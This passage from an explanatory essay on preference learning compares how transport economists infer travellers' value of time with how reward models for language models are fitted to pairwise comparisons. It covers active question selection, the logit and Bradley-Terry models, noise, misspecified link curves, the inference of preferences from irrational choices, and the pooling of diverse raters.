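Most developers therefore arrange comparisons in advance. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, a language model scored four answers to each request, and the best was paired with one of the other three at random. Because the same rule applies to every request, many judgements go to pairs whose outcome was predictable.

Active methods, such as Shi and Knox's algorithm for car journeys, use earlier answers to pick the next comparison. In an early example, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) inferred what people wanted from a self-driving car. The algorithm generated each comparison so that the answer would rule out as much of the remaining set of reward functions as possible. In a driving simulation, it approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their comparisons this way.

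Choosing questions to remove the most volume can produce pairs that people can't tell apart. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found several such pairs when it tested the approach with simulated users and with people, some of whom watched a physical robot. If two options are nearly identical, the person's answer is close to a coin toss. An algorithm that looks for answers it can't predict may then select the pair, although the answer carries almost no information. Selecting for information gain addresses this by favouring questions whose answers are hard for the algorithm to predict but easy for the person to give. With simulated users, this reduced the share of wrong answers, and the algorithm learned faster.

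The same applies to travel. Offers to save 36 seconds for 10p and two hours for £20 both have a boundary rate of £10 an hour, but few people could say whether saving 36 seconds is worth 10p to them.

Liu and colleagues connect active methods to the statistical theory of experimental design, which also guided the design of the questions in the 2014–15 British survey. The designer starts with a rough guess at the weights and selects the questions that should make the final estimates most precise. An algorithm can also choose whom to ask. A question with a boundary rate of £20 an hour is more useful for a traveller whose value of time is probably near £20 than for one whose value is probably near £5. Liu and colleagues caution that for large neural reward models, these calculations rely on approximations that researchers have not fully tested.

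Much recent work tries to track a reward model's uncertainty. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) update an estimate of this uncertainty after each comparison and use it to choose the next one. Their method needed fewer comparisons than other methods of its type on standard simulated control tasks.

Results for language models conflict. Melikidze and colleagues collected answers from 30 models, predicted each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction, and used the predictions to select one pair of answers for each request. A large language model then judged the pair in place of human raters, and the researchers updated the reward model before the next batch. Their best methods matched or beat the fixed rules with as few as one-sixth of the judgements.

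Those methods chose pairs in which one answer was likely to be much better than the other, since earlier research had found that large gaps make good training material. This seems to contradict *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs, as in the halving search, which put each boundary rate in the middle of the remaining range. But the aims differ. Melikidze and colleagues measured how well the trained models answered questions and ranked answers, and a model can do both well without anyone knowing a user's trade-off rate precisely. To measure the rate itself, a developer would still need comparisons near the boundary.

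*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection even for training. The researchers trained four language models on comparisons between the models' own answers, choosing the pairs either at random or by an active method that also favoured large predicted gaps. The active method did not consistently produce better answers, and each round took about 20 times as long. Its clearest advantage was with one small model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed when the pairs were random.

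Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers are already varied enough for random pairs to work well. Melikidze and colleagues used 30 models of very different quality, so their algorithm may have had more to gain from choosing pairs carefully. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models with at most seven billion parameters, so larger models or other methods might give a different result.

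### Outputs unlike those compared

Any algorithm for picking comparisons is limited to the outputs it has. If accuracy and length always rise together in those outputs, as in the earlier table, no order of questions will distinguish the table's three users. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general requirement that the comparisons cover every direction in which the features can differ, because analysts estimate rewards from differences between features.

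*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that the comparisons may vary too little in some directions to support strong guarantees, even when every kind of output has some chance of appearing. If short, accurate answers turned up in one pair out of ten thousand, the dataset would include them, but the estimated weight on length would remain very uncertain.

Suppose the company adds a setting that takes 20 minutes and gets 99% of questions right. Compared with the thorough setting, which takes 60 seconds and gets 95% right, its boundary rate is 1,140 seconds ÷ 4 points = 285 seconds a point. The user's earlier choices put her trade-off rate between 2 and 6 seconds a point, so the weighted sum predicts that she will refuse. This assumes that her rate stays the same for long waits and for the last few points of accuracy, but she might happily wait 20 minutes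 for an answer about the dose of a medicine. Goldszmidt and colleagues found that Lyft customers' value of time was higher over longer waits, so their rate was not constant either.

If the new setting also sends emails on her behalf, the earlier choices are no help. None of the old settings sent emails, so the difference in that feature was zero in every comparison. Any weight on it, positive or negative and of any size, fits her answers equally well.

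Training makes such gaps more serious because it changes the outputs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that methods which train directly on a fixed set of comparisons get no signal about good answers missing from the set. Methods that generate new answers during training can find them, but a reward model then has to score answers unlike any that people compared. As the language model moves further from its starting point, the reward model's scores can keep rising after the true quality of the answers has begun to fall. Some developers therefore alternate between training the language model and collecting comparisons of its latest answers. The user of the assistant could test the rate of 285 seconds a point directly with a single comparison between the thorough setting and the 20-minute one.

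## What can be inferred when choosers make mistakes?

That one comparison would settle the question only if the user never chose by mistake, and the limits on the traveller's value of time depend on the same assumption. But people misread timetables, hurry and get distracted. Suppose an hour is worth only £6 to the traveller. The train saves her two hours, worth £12 to her, for an extra £20, yet she may still take it by mistake on some mornings. Because she can make mistakes, every value of time remains possible after a single choice.

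A choice is still evidence of how someone values time, even if people sometimes choose by mistake. Suppose a traveller who values time at £6 an hour would take the train on 12% of mornings, and one who values time at £12 an hour would take it on 73%. If we see a traveller take the train, the odds that she values time at £12 rather than £6 rise about sixfold. This calculation needs a formula for how often people choose each option, given their value of time.

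### The logit model

Economists usually use the logit model. For the coach and train, the probability that she takes the train is

P(train) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(2v − 20))).

v is her value of time in pounds per hour, so the train's advantage in pounds is 2v − 20, which is what the two hours are worth to her minus the £20 they cost. The noise scale s measures how consistently she picks the option that is worth more to her. Her probability of taking the train is 50% when the advantage is zero, and it rises smoothly towards 100% as the advantage grows. A larger s makes the rise steeper, so despite its name, a higher noise scale means fewer mistakes.

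The logit formula comes from adding a random part to each option's utility to cover everything the analyst can't see. The traveller picks the option with the higher total. The formula gives the choice probabilities if the random parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail.

Kallus credits the economist Daniel McFadden with formalising this random-utility approach in 1974 and introducing the logit as a practical way to estimate preferences from choices. *The value of travel time* (Ojeda-Cabral, Batley and Hess, 2016) traces the approach's use for travel time to McFadden and to Daly and Zachary (1975). The version for pairs is older, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites Thurstone (1927) and Bradley and Terry (1952) among the forerunners of today's reward models.

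Developers of language models call it the Bradley-Terry model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that the model assigns to the answers. The difference in reward takes the place of s(2v − 20). Training adjusts the reward model to lower a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice people actually made. If it gave that choice a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31, and if it gave it 27%, the penalty is 1.31.

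This formula has no separate noise scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it from a more general model that divides the difference in reward by a noise scale. The standard form fixes that scale at one, so the size of the inferred reward differences depends on how consistent the raters were.

### Careful or careless?

Suppose the traveller makes the journey 100 times and takes the train 73 times. A value of time of £12 an hour with a noise scale of 0.25 per pound fits this record. The two hours are then worth £24, £4 more than they cost, and 0.25 × 4 = 1, for which the formula gives a 73% chance of taking the train. But £20 an hour with a scale of 0.05 fits equally well, because the advantage is then £20 and 0.05 × 20 is also 1. She may value time slightly above the boundary rate and choose carefully, or value it highly and choose carelessly. We could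 not distinguish these explanations by observing more journeys at the same fares.

A change in the fare would. If the train goes up to £40, the same two hours cost £30 more than the coach, and the predictions separate:

| Extra cost of the train | Boundary rate | Prediction if v = £12 and s = 0.25 | Prediction if v = £20 and s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £10 an hour | 73% take the train | 73% take the train |
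| £30 | £15 an hour | 18% | 62% |

The two shares are enough to work out both unknowns. In the logit model, the logarithm of the odds that she takes the train equals s times the train's advantage. A share of 73% gives log-odds of 1, and a share of 18% gives −1.5. The log-odds fell by 2.5 when the cost rose by £10, so s is 0.25. At an extra cost of £24, the log-odds would be zero and she would take the train half the time. Two hours are therefore worth £24 to her, and v is £12.

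We can set limits on her value of time without the logit formula. If we assume only that she takes the better option more often than not, the 73% share implies that her value of time is above £10 an hour, and the 18% share implies that it is below £15. Two error-free choices would have given the same limits. This reasoning applies to one person's repeated choices, because in data from many people, differences between them can be mistaken for random errors.

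### Why the noise scale cancels

An analyst who fits a logit model estimates one weight for cost and another for time. For the careful traveller, these are 0.25 per pound and 3 per hour. Both weights contain the same noise scale, so it cancels when the analyst divides 3 by 0.25, giving a value of time of £12 an hour.

Suppose she also makes the journey after night shifts, when she is tired and her noise scale falls to 0.05. Her weights fall to 0.05 and 0.6, but their ratio is still £12 an hour. An analyst who compared the raw weights would wrongly conclude that time and money mattered only a fifth as much to her after a night shift. *Using nonparametrics to specify a model* (Fosgerau, 2007) points out that analysts have to fix either the size of the weights or the amount of noise by convention.

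Raw rewards also depend on how attentively people choose. Suppose two groups of users would all wait 4 seconds for one more point of accuracy, and that for both groups the assistant's careful setting is better than its quick one by the equivalent of 20 seconds. If one group chooses attentively, with a noise scale of 0.05 per second, and the other chooses in a hurry, with a scale of 0.01, a reward model will put the careful setting ahead by 1.0 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. A developer who compares these reward gaps could wrongly conclude that the first group values the careful setting five times as much. Reporting the rate of 4 seconds per point avoids this error because the rate is the same for both groups.

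However, the scale cancels only if it is the same for every comparison used to estimate the two weights. A rater may judge two long reports less consistently than two one-line answers that differ just as much in quality. The reward model will then learn too small a difference between the reports. In travel research, a similar problem has changed estimates of the value of time.

### Noise in the total or noise in the rate

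The model so far is a random-utility model, which adds the random error to each option's total value. Random valuation instead adds it to the trade-off rate. The traveller compares her value of time with the boundary rate, and the comparison is noisy. If Δt is the time saved and Δc the extra cost, her log-odds on the faster option are

random utility: s(vΔt − Δc)

random valuation: m(v − Δc/Δt)

where m is the noise scale for rates. If she never made mistakes, the formulas would always agree on which option she takes, because vΔt − Δc is just Δt times (v − Δc/Δt). They disagree on how often she errs. With random utility, she is more decisive when more time and money are at stake. With random valuation, only the rate matters.

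For example, let v be £12 an hour, and choose the scales so that both formulas give 73% for the original journey. All the offers below have a boundary rate of £10 an hour:

| Offer | Share accepting, random utility | Share accepting, random valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Save two hours for £20 | 73% | 73% |
| Save one hour for £10 | 62% | 73% |
| Save 36 seconds for 10p | 50% | 73% |

Random valuation has tended to fit survey data better, although random utility seems more realistic for the 36 seconds. Fosgerau tested the two on a survey of bus and train passengers without assuming a particular distribution for the errors. Suppose we plot each question by its time saving and extra cost, then draw lines through the questions on which equal shares of people chose the slow option. Random utility predicts parallel lines, and random valuation predicts lines that fan out from zero. The passengers'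 choices fitted random valuation better. But their value of time also varied with the size of the saving on offer, which standard theory doesn't predict, so random valuation with a single fixed distribution of values didn't fully explain the choices.

Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues fitted both models to 10,598 choices by British drivers in 1994 and 17,020 by Danish drivers in 2004. In the simplest version, the estimated value of time for British drivers was £2.93 an hour with random utility and £1.93 with random valuation. For Danish drivers, it was 38 kroner an hour with random utility and 20.5 with random valuation. Random valuation fitted the choices better in every version they tried.

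National studies use different models. Dekker and colleagues report that Britain and Norway use random valuation, while Germany and the Netherlands use random utility. The Dutch researchers stayed with random utility partly because they felt that no one understood well enough why the two models gave different values. Random valuation also needs a single boundary rate, so analysts couldn't apply it directly to choices between chatbot answers that differ in accuracy, speed and length.

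Ojeda-Cabral and Chorus (2016), in *Value of travel time changes*, investigated the gap by simulation. They generated 18 sets of 10,004 choices by imaginary travellers who all valued time at 10 pence a minute, or £6 an hour. In half of the sets the travellers chose by random utility, and in the other half by random valuation. The researchers also varied the amount of noise and the range of time savings, then fitted both models to every set. These are their estimates of the £6 when the savings ranged from 0 to 60 minutes:

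| How the travellers chose | Amount of noise | Random-utility estimate | Random-valuation estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility | Moderate | £6.06 | £12.60 |
| Random valuation | Moderate | £4.55 | £5.98 |
| Random utility | High | £5.85 | £13.44 |
| Random valuation | High | £3.62 | £6.18 |

The correct model's estimate was close to £6 each time, while the wrong model's could be wrong by a factor of two. When every saving was 10 minutes, the models gave identical estimates, because a constant Δt only rescales the noise. When there was almost no noise, both recovered the £6 whatever the time savings. Varying the time savings is otherwise good survey design, but it makes it more important that the model puts the noise in the right place.

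Ojeda-Cabral and Chorus advise analysts to trust whichever model fits better, because in their simulations the correct model always fit better when the two differed. That advice is reasonable if one of the two models is true. But random valuation usually gives the lower estimate in real surveys, and it never did in their simulated datasets. Dekker and colleagues suggest that random utility overestimates the value of time when noise grows with the time saving, but in the simulation it underestimated the value in that situation. Real choices probably depend on something that neither simulated process included, perhaps differences between travellers, so the better-fitting model could still be wrong.

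### When the assumed curve is wrong

Even if the noise is in the right place, the link function, which turns an option's advantage into the probability of choosing it, may not be logistic.

Suppose the traveller values her time at £12 an hour and usually follows the logit model, with a scale of 0.25. But on one trip in ten she is on the phone and boards whichever vehicle is nearer, which is the train half the time. An analyst who doesn't know this offers to save her the two hours for £4, and later for £12. She takes the train on 94.4% and then 90.7% of trips. Fitting the logit model to these choices, the analyst concludes from the small fall that she barely responds to price, and estimates her value of time at about £23 an hour.

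If the analyst had offered prices of £20 and £28, the traveller would have taken the train on 71% and 29% of trips, and the same wrong formula would have given £12. She splits her trips evenly at £24 with or without the phone, so the analyst can find that price by asking about prices on either side of it. When every question is far below her value of time, the analyst has to extrapolate, and the estimate depends on the assumed curve.

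Reward models have the same weakness. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that if the logistic link is correct, the log-odds of each choice equal the difference in true reward, so the best-fitting scores are the true ones. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested methods that assume a logistic link on two simulated control tasks where the true link was linear. Most performed much worse than when the assumption was correct, including the standard procedure of fitting a reward model and then training on its scores. The paper's own method, which relies on the direction of a preference and not its strength, performed about equally well in both cases.

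No link can fit preferences that run in a circle, because no set of scores can reproduce them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, in which A beats B 98% of the time, B beats C 94% of the time, and C beats A 64% of the time. Judged by average log-odds, raters in the example favour one pair of answers over the other, but the fitted Bradley-Terry model gives the favoured pair the lower average reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that real preferences often violate the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions, which include the absence of circles, a single score for each answer, and no effects of individual raters.

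### Leaving the curve unknown

Kallus drops the logistic assumption but still assumes that choices depend on the difference in reward. This gives a single-index model, in which one number, the index, summarises everything about a pair that affects the choice. The probability of choosing an option rises with the index along an unknown curve. One of Kallus's methods estimates this curve by averaging the choices on pairs with similar index values, an idea taken from Klein and Spady's 1993 estimator. Fosgerau had applied Klein and Spady's estimator to travel choices in 2007.

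Economists normally use such estimators to recover the weights. Kallus instead uses them to find the language model that would earn the most reward without differing too much from the starting model. The methods search directly over language models. They treat each model as the best one for some reward and choose the model whose implied reward best fits people's choices.

Kallus compared three versions of the method against direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that also skips the separate reward model but assumes a logistic link. The simulation had ten possible actions and 1,000 comparisons. Kallus started with a logistic link and changed it in steps until choosers picked almost at random between options with similar rewards. All the methods did well with the logistic link. DPO got steadily worse as the link changed, while the averaging method earned the most reward throughout.

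A small test with a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave similar results. Kallus generated two answers to each of 5,000 requests, scored them with an existing reward model, and simulated choices from those scores. DPO again did worse as the link moved away from the logistic. The averaging method was noisy this time, and the most stable alternative was one that compares pairs with other pairs. The experiment had only four runs and no human raters, so it shows that the approach can work on a language model but not how much it would help with real preferences.

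The approach still assumes that every pair with the same difference in reward has the same choice probability. Random valuation violates this assumption. If v is £12, saving two hours for £20 and saving half an hour for £2 both leave the traveller £4 better off. With the scales used above, she accepts the two-hour offer 73% of the time and the half-hour offer 98% of the time, so no single curve relating reward difference to choice probability can fit both.

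Kallus's guarantees also require that the answers vary enough and that the method can reach the best language model. If it can't, each version settles on its own best approximation, which may be far from the best available.

A weaker assumption, which Manski introduced in the 1970s, is that people choose the better option more than half the time on every pair, with a curve that may differ from pair to pair. This assumption put the traveller's value between £10 and £15. When the reward is a weighted sum, the assumption can be enough to recover the ratio of the weights, but the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of choices, so halving the error takes eight times as many choices. Kallus argues that for a flexible reward model, choices under this assumption generally show only which answer in each pair is better.

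### Preferences or systematic errors?

People can also err consistently in one direction. Suppose an hour is worth £6 to the traveller, but she always counts each hour saved as two. At every fare, she will buy the same tickets as a traveller who judges time correctly and values it at £12 an hour, so no one could detect the error from her ticket purchases alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They divide a person into a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. They assume that an observer sees only her actions but knows what she would do in every situation, so the problem can't be due to a lack of data.

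If a chooser may make mistakes of any kind, every possible reward is consistent with her behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and simply produce the actions she takes. An AI system that relies on this evidence to serve her wants can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Suppose all the traveller does is follow the rule "take the train if it costs up to £24 more". One very short explanation is that she wants nothing and follows the rule out of habit. Another is that she wants only to follow the rule. Either explanation needs a program barely longer than the rule itself.

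A realistic explanation would have to specify the chooser's biases in detail. Their example is anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation is longer than the empty explanations, so a search for the simplest one would reject it.

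In their simplest counterexample, the traveller wants to lose time and money but always picks the option she likes less. This explanation of her choices is only slightly longer than the ordinary one, since it adds two minus signs. Her trade-off rate is still £12 an hour, because both weights change sign and their ratio stays the same. But an assistant that accepted this explanation would look for slow, expensive tickets.

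Kallus's averaging method has the same ambiguity, because it can't distinguish a reward from its negative. Kallus resolves this after training by choosing the sign for which people tend to pick the option with the higher reward. This is a sensible assumption about people, but the method can't learn it from their choices.

One objection to Armstrong and Mindermann is that their argument would also apply to physics, where we could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that merely lists every event. Yet preferring simple theories has worked well for physicists. A realistic account of a person could be long and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, if her behaviour really does come from complicated wants and biases. The explanation from habit would then be slightly longer, because it has to contain a description of the same behaviour. This objection counts against their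 conjecture about length, but it does not help with the reversed traveller, whose explanation is about as short as the ordinary one however complicated people are.

Whether we need to separate her wants from her errors depends on what the inference is for. We can predict which ticket she will buy without separating them, but an assistant that is supposed to choose better than she does must separate them to correct her errors while respecting what she wants.

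Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Observation alone can't supply these judgements, so people must share some assumptions about what is reasonable to want and how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would determine the rest. Asking the person which of her choices were mistakes is less reliable than it sounds, since people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

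*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) discusses attempts to learn the biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one such method, which starts from a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour. This starting point is itself a normative assumption, because it favours explanations in which the person is nearly rational.

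A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can move towards one of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person avoids the risk whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from her choice which she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The observer can then infer her preference, but only if he already knows that she is over-optimistic.

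### What transport economists assume

Transport economists settle the matter by assumption. According to Dekker and colleagues, the standard theory assumes that travellers maximise their utility within limits on money and time. The simplest models treat whatever the theory doesn't explain as independent random error. The 2014–15 British study also used a distribution that allows only positive values of time, which rules out both the reversed traveller and anyone who enjoys the journey enough to prolong it.

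The British study made an exception for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains. Suppose a traveller would pay only £4 to arrive an hour sooner than usual but would want £16 to arrive an hour later. The analysts modelled this asymmetry, then removed it by taking the geometric mean of the two values, here £8 an hour. Dekker and colleagues note that the German and Dutch studies did not model it in this way. They advise researchers to decide openly whether to include such behaviour in a policy value, because it conflicts with standard theory's assumption that travellers are rational. Researchers can use the data to measure how strongly people resist a loss, but not to determine whether a government should count that resistance as an error or as part of what people want.

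A developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model makes a similar decision, usually without discussing it. If two-thirds of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the fitted model gives the wrong answer a reward 0.69 higher.

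## Whose trade-off is measured when many people's choices are pooled?

When two-thirds of choices favor the confident wrong answer, every rater might pick it two times out of three, or two-thirds of the raters might always pick it and the rest never. The fitted model gives the answer the same reward in both cases. So far, we have mostly explained such variation as one person's mistakes. Transport economists sometimes do the opposite, ignoring mistakes and attributing all the variation to differences between people.

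### Tracing a distribution from single choices

Suppose researchers ask 4,000 travellers one question each. Every question offers to save an hour for an extra £5, £10, £15 or £20, and the researchers assign these costs at random. If nobody makes a mistake, a traveller pays only if her value of time is above the boundary rate in her question. The share who pay £10 is therefore the share of all travellers who value an hour at more than £10. With invented results, the reasoning goes like this:

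| Boundary rate, per hour | Share who pay | What the share adds |
|---|---|---|
| £5 | 80% | 20% of travellers value an hour at less than £5 |
| £10 | 40% | 40% value it at £5 to £10 |
| £15 | 20% | 20% value it at £10 to £15 |
| £20 | 10% | 10% value it at £15 to £20, and 10% at more than £20 |

With 1,000 travellers at each rate, sampling error would move these shares by only about three percentage points. The researchers would know the distribution quite well, although each traveller's answer gives only an upper or a lower bound on her value. The rates need to be assigned at random, because if the researchers had put the £20 question mainly to rich travellers, more people would have paid and high values would have looked more common than they are.

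The mean depends on how far above £20 the top 10% value an hour, which the table doesn't show. If we take the midpoint of each band, the other 90% of travellers contribute £7.75 to the mean. If the top 10% value an hour at £25 on average, the mean is £10.25. If they value it at £100, the mean is £17.75.

### The missing 13%

Fosgerau ran into this problem in *Investigating the distribution of the value of travel time savings* (2006), which used a survey of Danish car drivers. Fosgerau's 2004 working paper gives the details. The drivers chose between car trips that differed only in time and cost, at boundary rates from 3 to 201 kroner an hour. Fosgerau estimated the share who refused at each rate by averaging the choices made at nearby rates, so he didn't have to assume a shape for the distribution. Refusals rose with the rate, as expected, but 13% still paid at 201 kroner (about €27) an hour.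 The survey's designers had picked rates to cover the likely range of the average, and many individual values lay above that range.

Fosgerau then fitted 16 standard distributions to the same choices. The best-fitting ones gave means between 59 and 96 kroner an hour. The lognormal, a popular distribution with a long upper tail, gave 251 kroner, and a distribution with an even longer tail gave about 340 million. The means differed so much mainly because the distributions differed above 201 kroner, where Fosgerau had no data.

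Fosgerau let each driver's value of time depend on her income, sex and age, and on details of the trip such as its length, purpose and congestion. For example, a 10% higher income went with a value of time about 7% higher. Suppose a driver's background suggests a value half the typical one. Her response to an offer at 200 kroner is then comparable to a typical driver's response to one at 400, so the same offers cover a wider range. At the top of this wider range, the share of drivers who paid fell to about zero, so Fosgerau could estimate a mean.

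Fosgerau's preferred estimate was 89 kroner an hour. It assumes that whatever the background variables leave unexplained has the same proportional spread for every driver. The estimate also still depended on the choice of curve. A lognormal gave about twice as much and fitted the choices slightly better, but he preferred a curve that ended where the data did. An ordinary logit model with the same background variables gave only 28 kroner. It assigns the same value of time to all drivers with the same background and trip, and treats every remaining difference as noise.

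### Doubling the highest price

The obvious remedy was to offer higher rates, which Börjesson, Fosgerau and Algers did in a Swedish survey with nearly the same design (*Catching the Tail*, 2012). After extensive piloting, they set rates from €0.50 to €50 an hour. Each of 1,317 drivers made eight choices based on a recent trip. The researchers drew the rates from six bands so that every driver faced both very low and very high ones.

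Almost all the Swedes refused to pay near €50 an hour. Between 87% and 93% of their values lay below €25, depending on the type of question, which roughly matches the Danish result. If the 13% of Danes who kept paying had ignored the cost, a similar share of Swedes should have paid at €50. Börjesson and colleagues conclude that most of those Danes really did value an hour at between €25 and €50, and that analysts, many of whom had discarded such respondents, should keep them. A comparison between two countries can't prove this, but the Swedish refusals are hard to explain if high payers never look at the price.

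The mean was about €7 an hour. Cutting off the distribution at €130 or at €200 changed the mean by at most €0.20, whereas the Danish mean had depended almost entirely on the part of the distribution beyond the range of the data.

Börjesson and colleagues also used the eight choices per driver to separate mistakes from lasting differences. A driver who accepts €20 but refuses €10 has probably made a mistake, whereas two drivers probably value time differently if one consistently accepts €20 and the other consistently refuses €5. In their basic model, a driver one standard deviation above the typical driver valued time about 3.4 times as highly. The figure was over seven in Fosgerau's lognormal model, but he treated every choice as if it came from a different person who made no errors, so some of that spread may be due to mistakes.

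### The mean, the median and a vote

A government that knows the whole distribution must still decide which feature of it to use, such as the median or the mean. Suppose a new railway would save each traveller in the invented table an hour, at a cost of £10 per traveller. The median traveller, who has as many people above her as below, values an hour at between £5 and £10, so the railway isn't worth £10 to her. If everyone paid £10, 60% would vote against it. But the total benefit exceeds the total cost if the mean is above £10, which requires only that the top 10% value an hour at more than £22.50 on average.

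A majority can also vote in favour when the median value of time is below the average cost, if people are charged different amounts. Suppose everyone's value of time stays the same, but the government charges the top 10% £55 each and everyone else £5, which still averages £10. Everyone outside the top group who values an hour at more than £5 now gains, so at least 70% vote in favour.

A benefit-cost ratio uses the mean because the mean multiplied by the number of travellers gives the total benefit. The mean therefore gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones, whereas in a vote a traveller who would gain £90 counts the same as one who would lose £1.

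### What a pooled reward model learns

Developers usually fit one reward model to comparisons from many raters, without including the rater's identity in the model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what such a reward represents. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's income or instructions.

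A Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons provably ranks the answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to appear and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

This ranking can differ from a majority vote. Suppose raters compare a brief answer, a full one, and a full one padded with repetition. Sixty per cent are in a hurry and rank them in that order. The other 40% like the full answer best and the brief one least. The brief answer is preferred to each of the others by 60% of raters, so its Borda count is 60%. The full answer is preferred to the brief one by 40% and to the padded one by 100%, so its Borda count is the average, 70%. The reward model therefore scores the full answer above the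 brief one, although most raters prefer the brief one. If the developers removed the padded answer from the comparisons, the brief answer would score higher.

Borda count also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the hurried raters falsely reported preferring the padded answer to the full one, the full answer's count would drop to 40% and the padded answer's would rise to only 50%, so their favourite, the brief answer, would score highest.

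The pooled reward does not always follow the average benefit either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for university. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and find the information a nuisance, so it is worth −1 to each of them and 20 to each of the others. The average benefit is 3.2, but the reward model learns to favor answers without the information, because 80% of users prefer them.

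More comparisons of this kind would not help, because every student would still make the same choice if the information were worth only 2 to each low-income student, which would make the average −0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from such comparisons alone. They also show that the usual method does recover it if people's differences from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. This condition fails for Pell Grants because opinions differ far more about them than about most other content.

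*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows what developers could do if they knew each rater's type. Suppose that one person of each type judges every pair, and that each follows the logit model. The odds that a person picks answer 1 are exp(Δ), where Δ is the difference in reward for her type. Multiplying the odds across types gives

P(all pick answer 1) ÷ P(all pick answer 2) = exp(sum of the Δs).

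The logarithm of this ratio, divided by the number of types, is the average difference in reward. The method works because even people who favour answer 2 sometimes pick answer 1, and they do so less often the more strongly they feel. The paper proves that with more than three types, any training loss that reliably leads to the best single model must ignore every pair on which the panel disagrees. A panel of ten types would rarely be unanimous on contentious questions, so most comparisons on those questions would go unused.

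### Can comparisons reveal the groups?

Developers seldom know the types in advance, so they would like to infer them from the choices, but this is difficult. Suppose raters split 50:50 between two answers. Each rater might be choosing at random, or half might firmly prefer one answer and half the other. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous judgements can distinguish these cases.

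Asking the same raters the same question twice can show whether an even split comes from raters who choose at random or from raters with firm but opposing preferences. Two different raters disagree half the time in either case, but a rater who chooses at random also disagrees with her own earlier answer half the time, while a rater with a firm preference never does. The second answer must be a fresh judgement, because a rater who chose at random and repeats her first answer from memory will appear to have a firm preference. A third explanation is that the raters had no preference and the form made them choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting raters abstain reveals how many such raters there are.

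Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a dataset in which each person makes one choice. The reward is a weighted sum of features, choices follow the logit model, and the weights vary from person to person. They prove that pairwise choices can't always identify the distribution of the weights. In their counterexample, half the people have one set of weights and the other half have the same weights with every sign reversed. If half like long answers exactly as much as the other half dislike them, every pair splits 50:50. The split would be the same if everyone's preferences were twice as strong, or if everyone were indifferent.

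Single pairwise choices were enough for the travellers because economists assume that everybody prefers to pay less. Under that assumption, no group's weights can be the reverse of another's. No assumption about people's preferences for answer length is equally safe.

Chidambaram and colleagues find a remedy in a 2012 theorem from econometrics. If each person picks a favourite from at least three options, the choices of unlimited people identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem needs the logit model and three further conditions:

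- The options' features must be able to vary in every direction around zero, so a dataset in which length and accuracy always rise together would fail.
- People's weights must be independent of the options they see.
- Extreme weights must be rare enough for the averages of the weights' powers to determine the distribution. The normal distribution meets this condition.

A third option helps distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. With two options, both populations split 50:50. In an invented example, people choose between a short, a medium and a long answer, and each step up in length is worth 2 on the logit scale to half the divided population and −2 to the other half. Only 12% of the divided population will pick the medium answer, because it is hardly anyone's favourite, compared with 33% of the indifferent population.

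The negative result also has limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that when a population contains two Bradley-Terry types, pairwise comparisons identify them except in rare special cases, such as when the two groups are exactly opposite. Developers can't rely on this result when there are more than two types or a continuous range of them.

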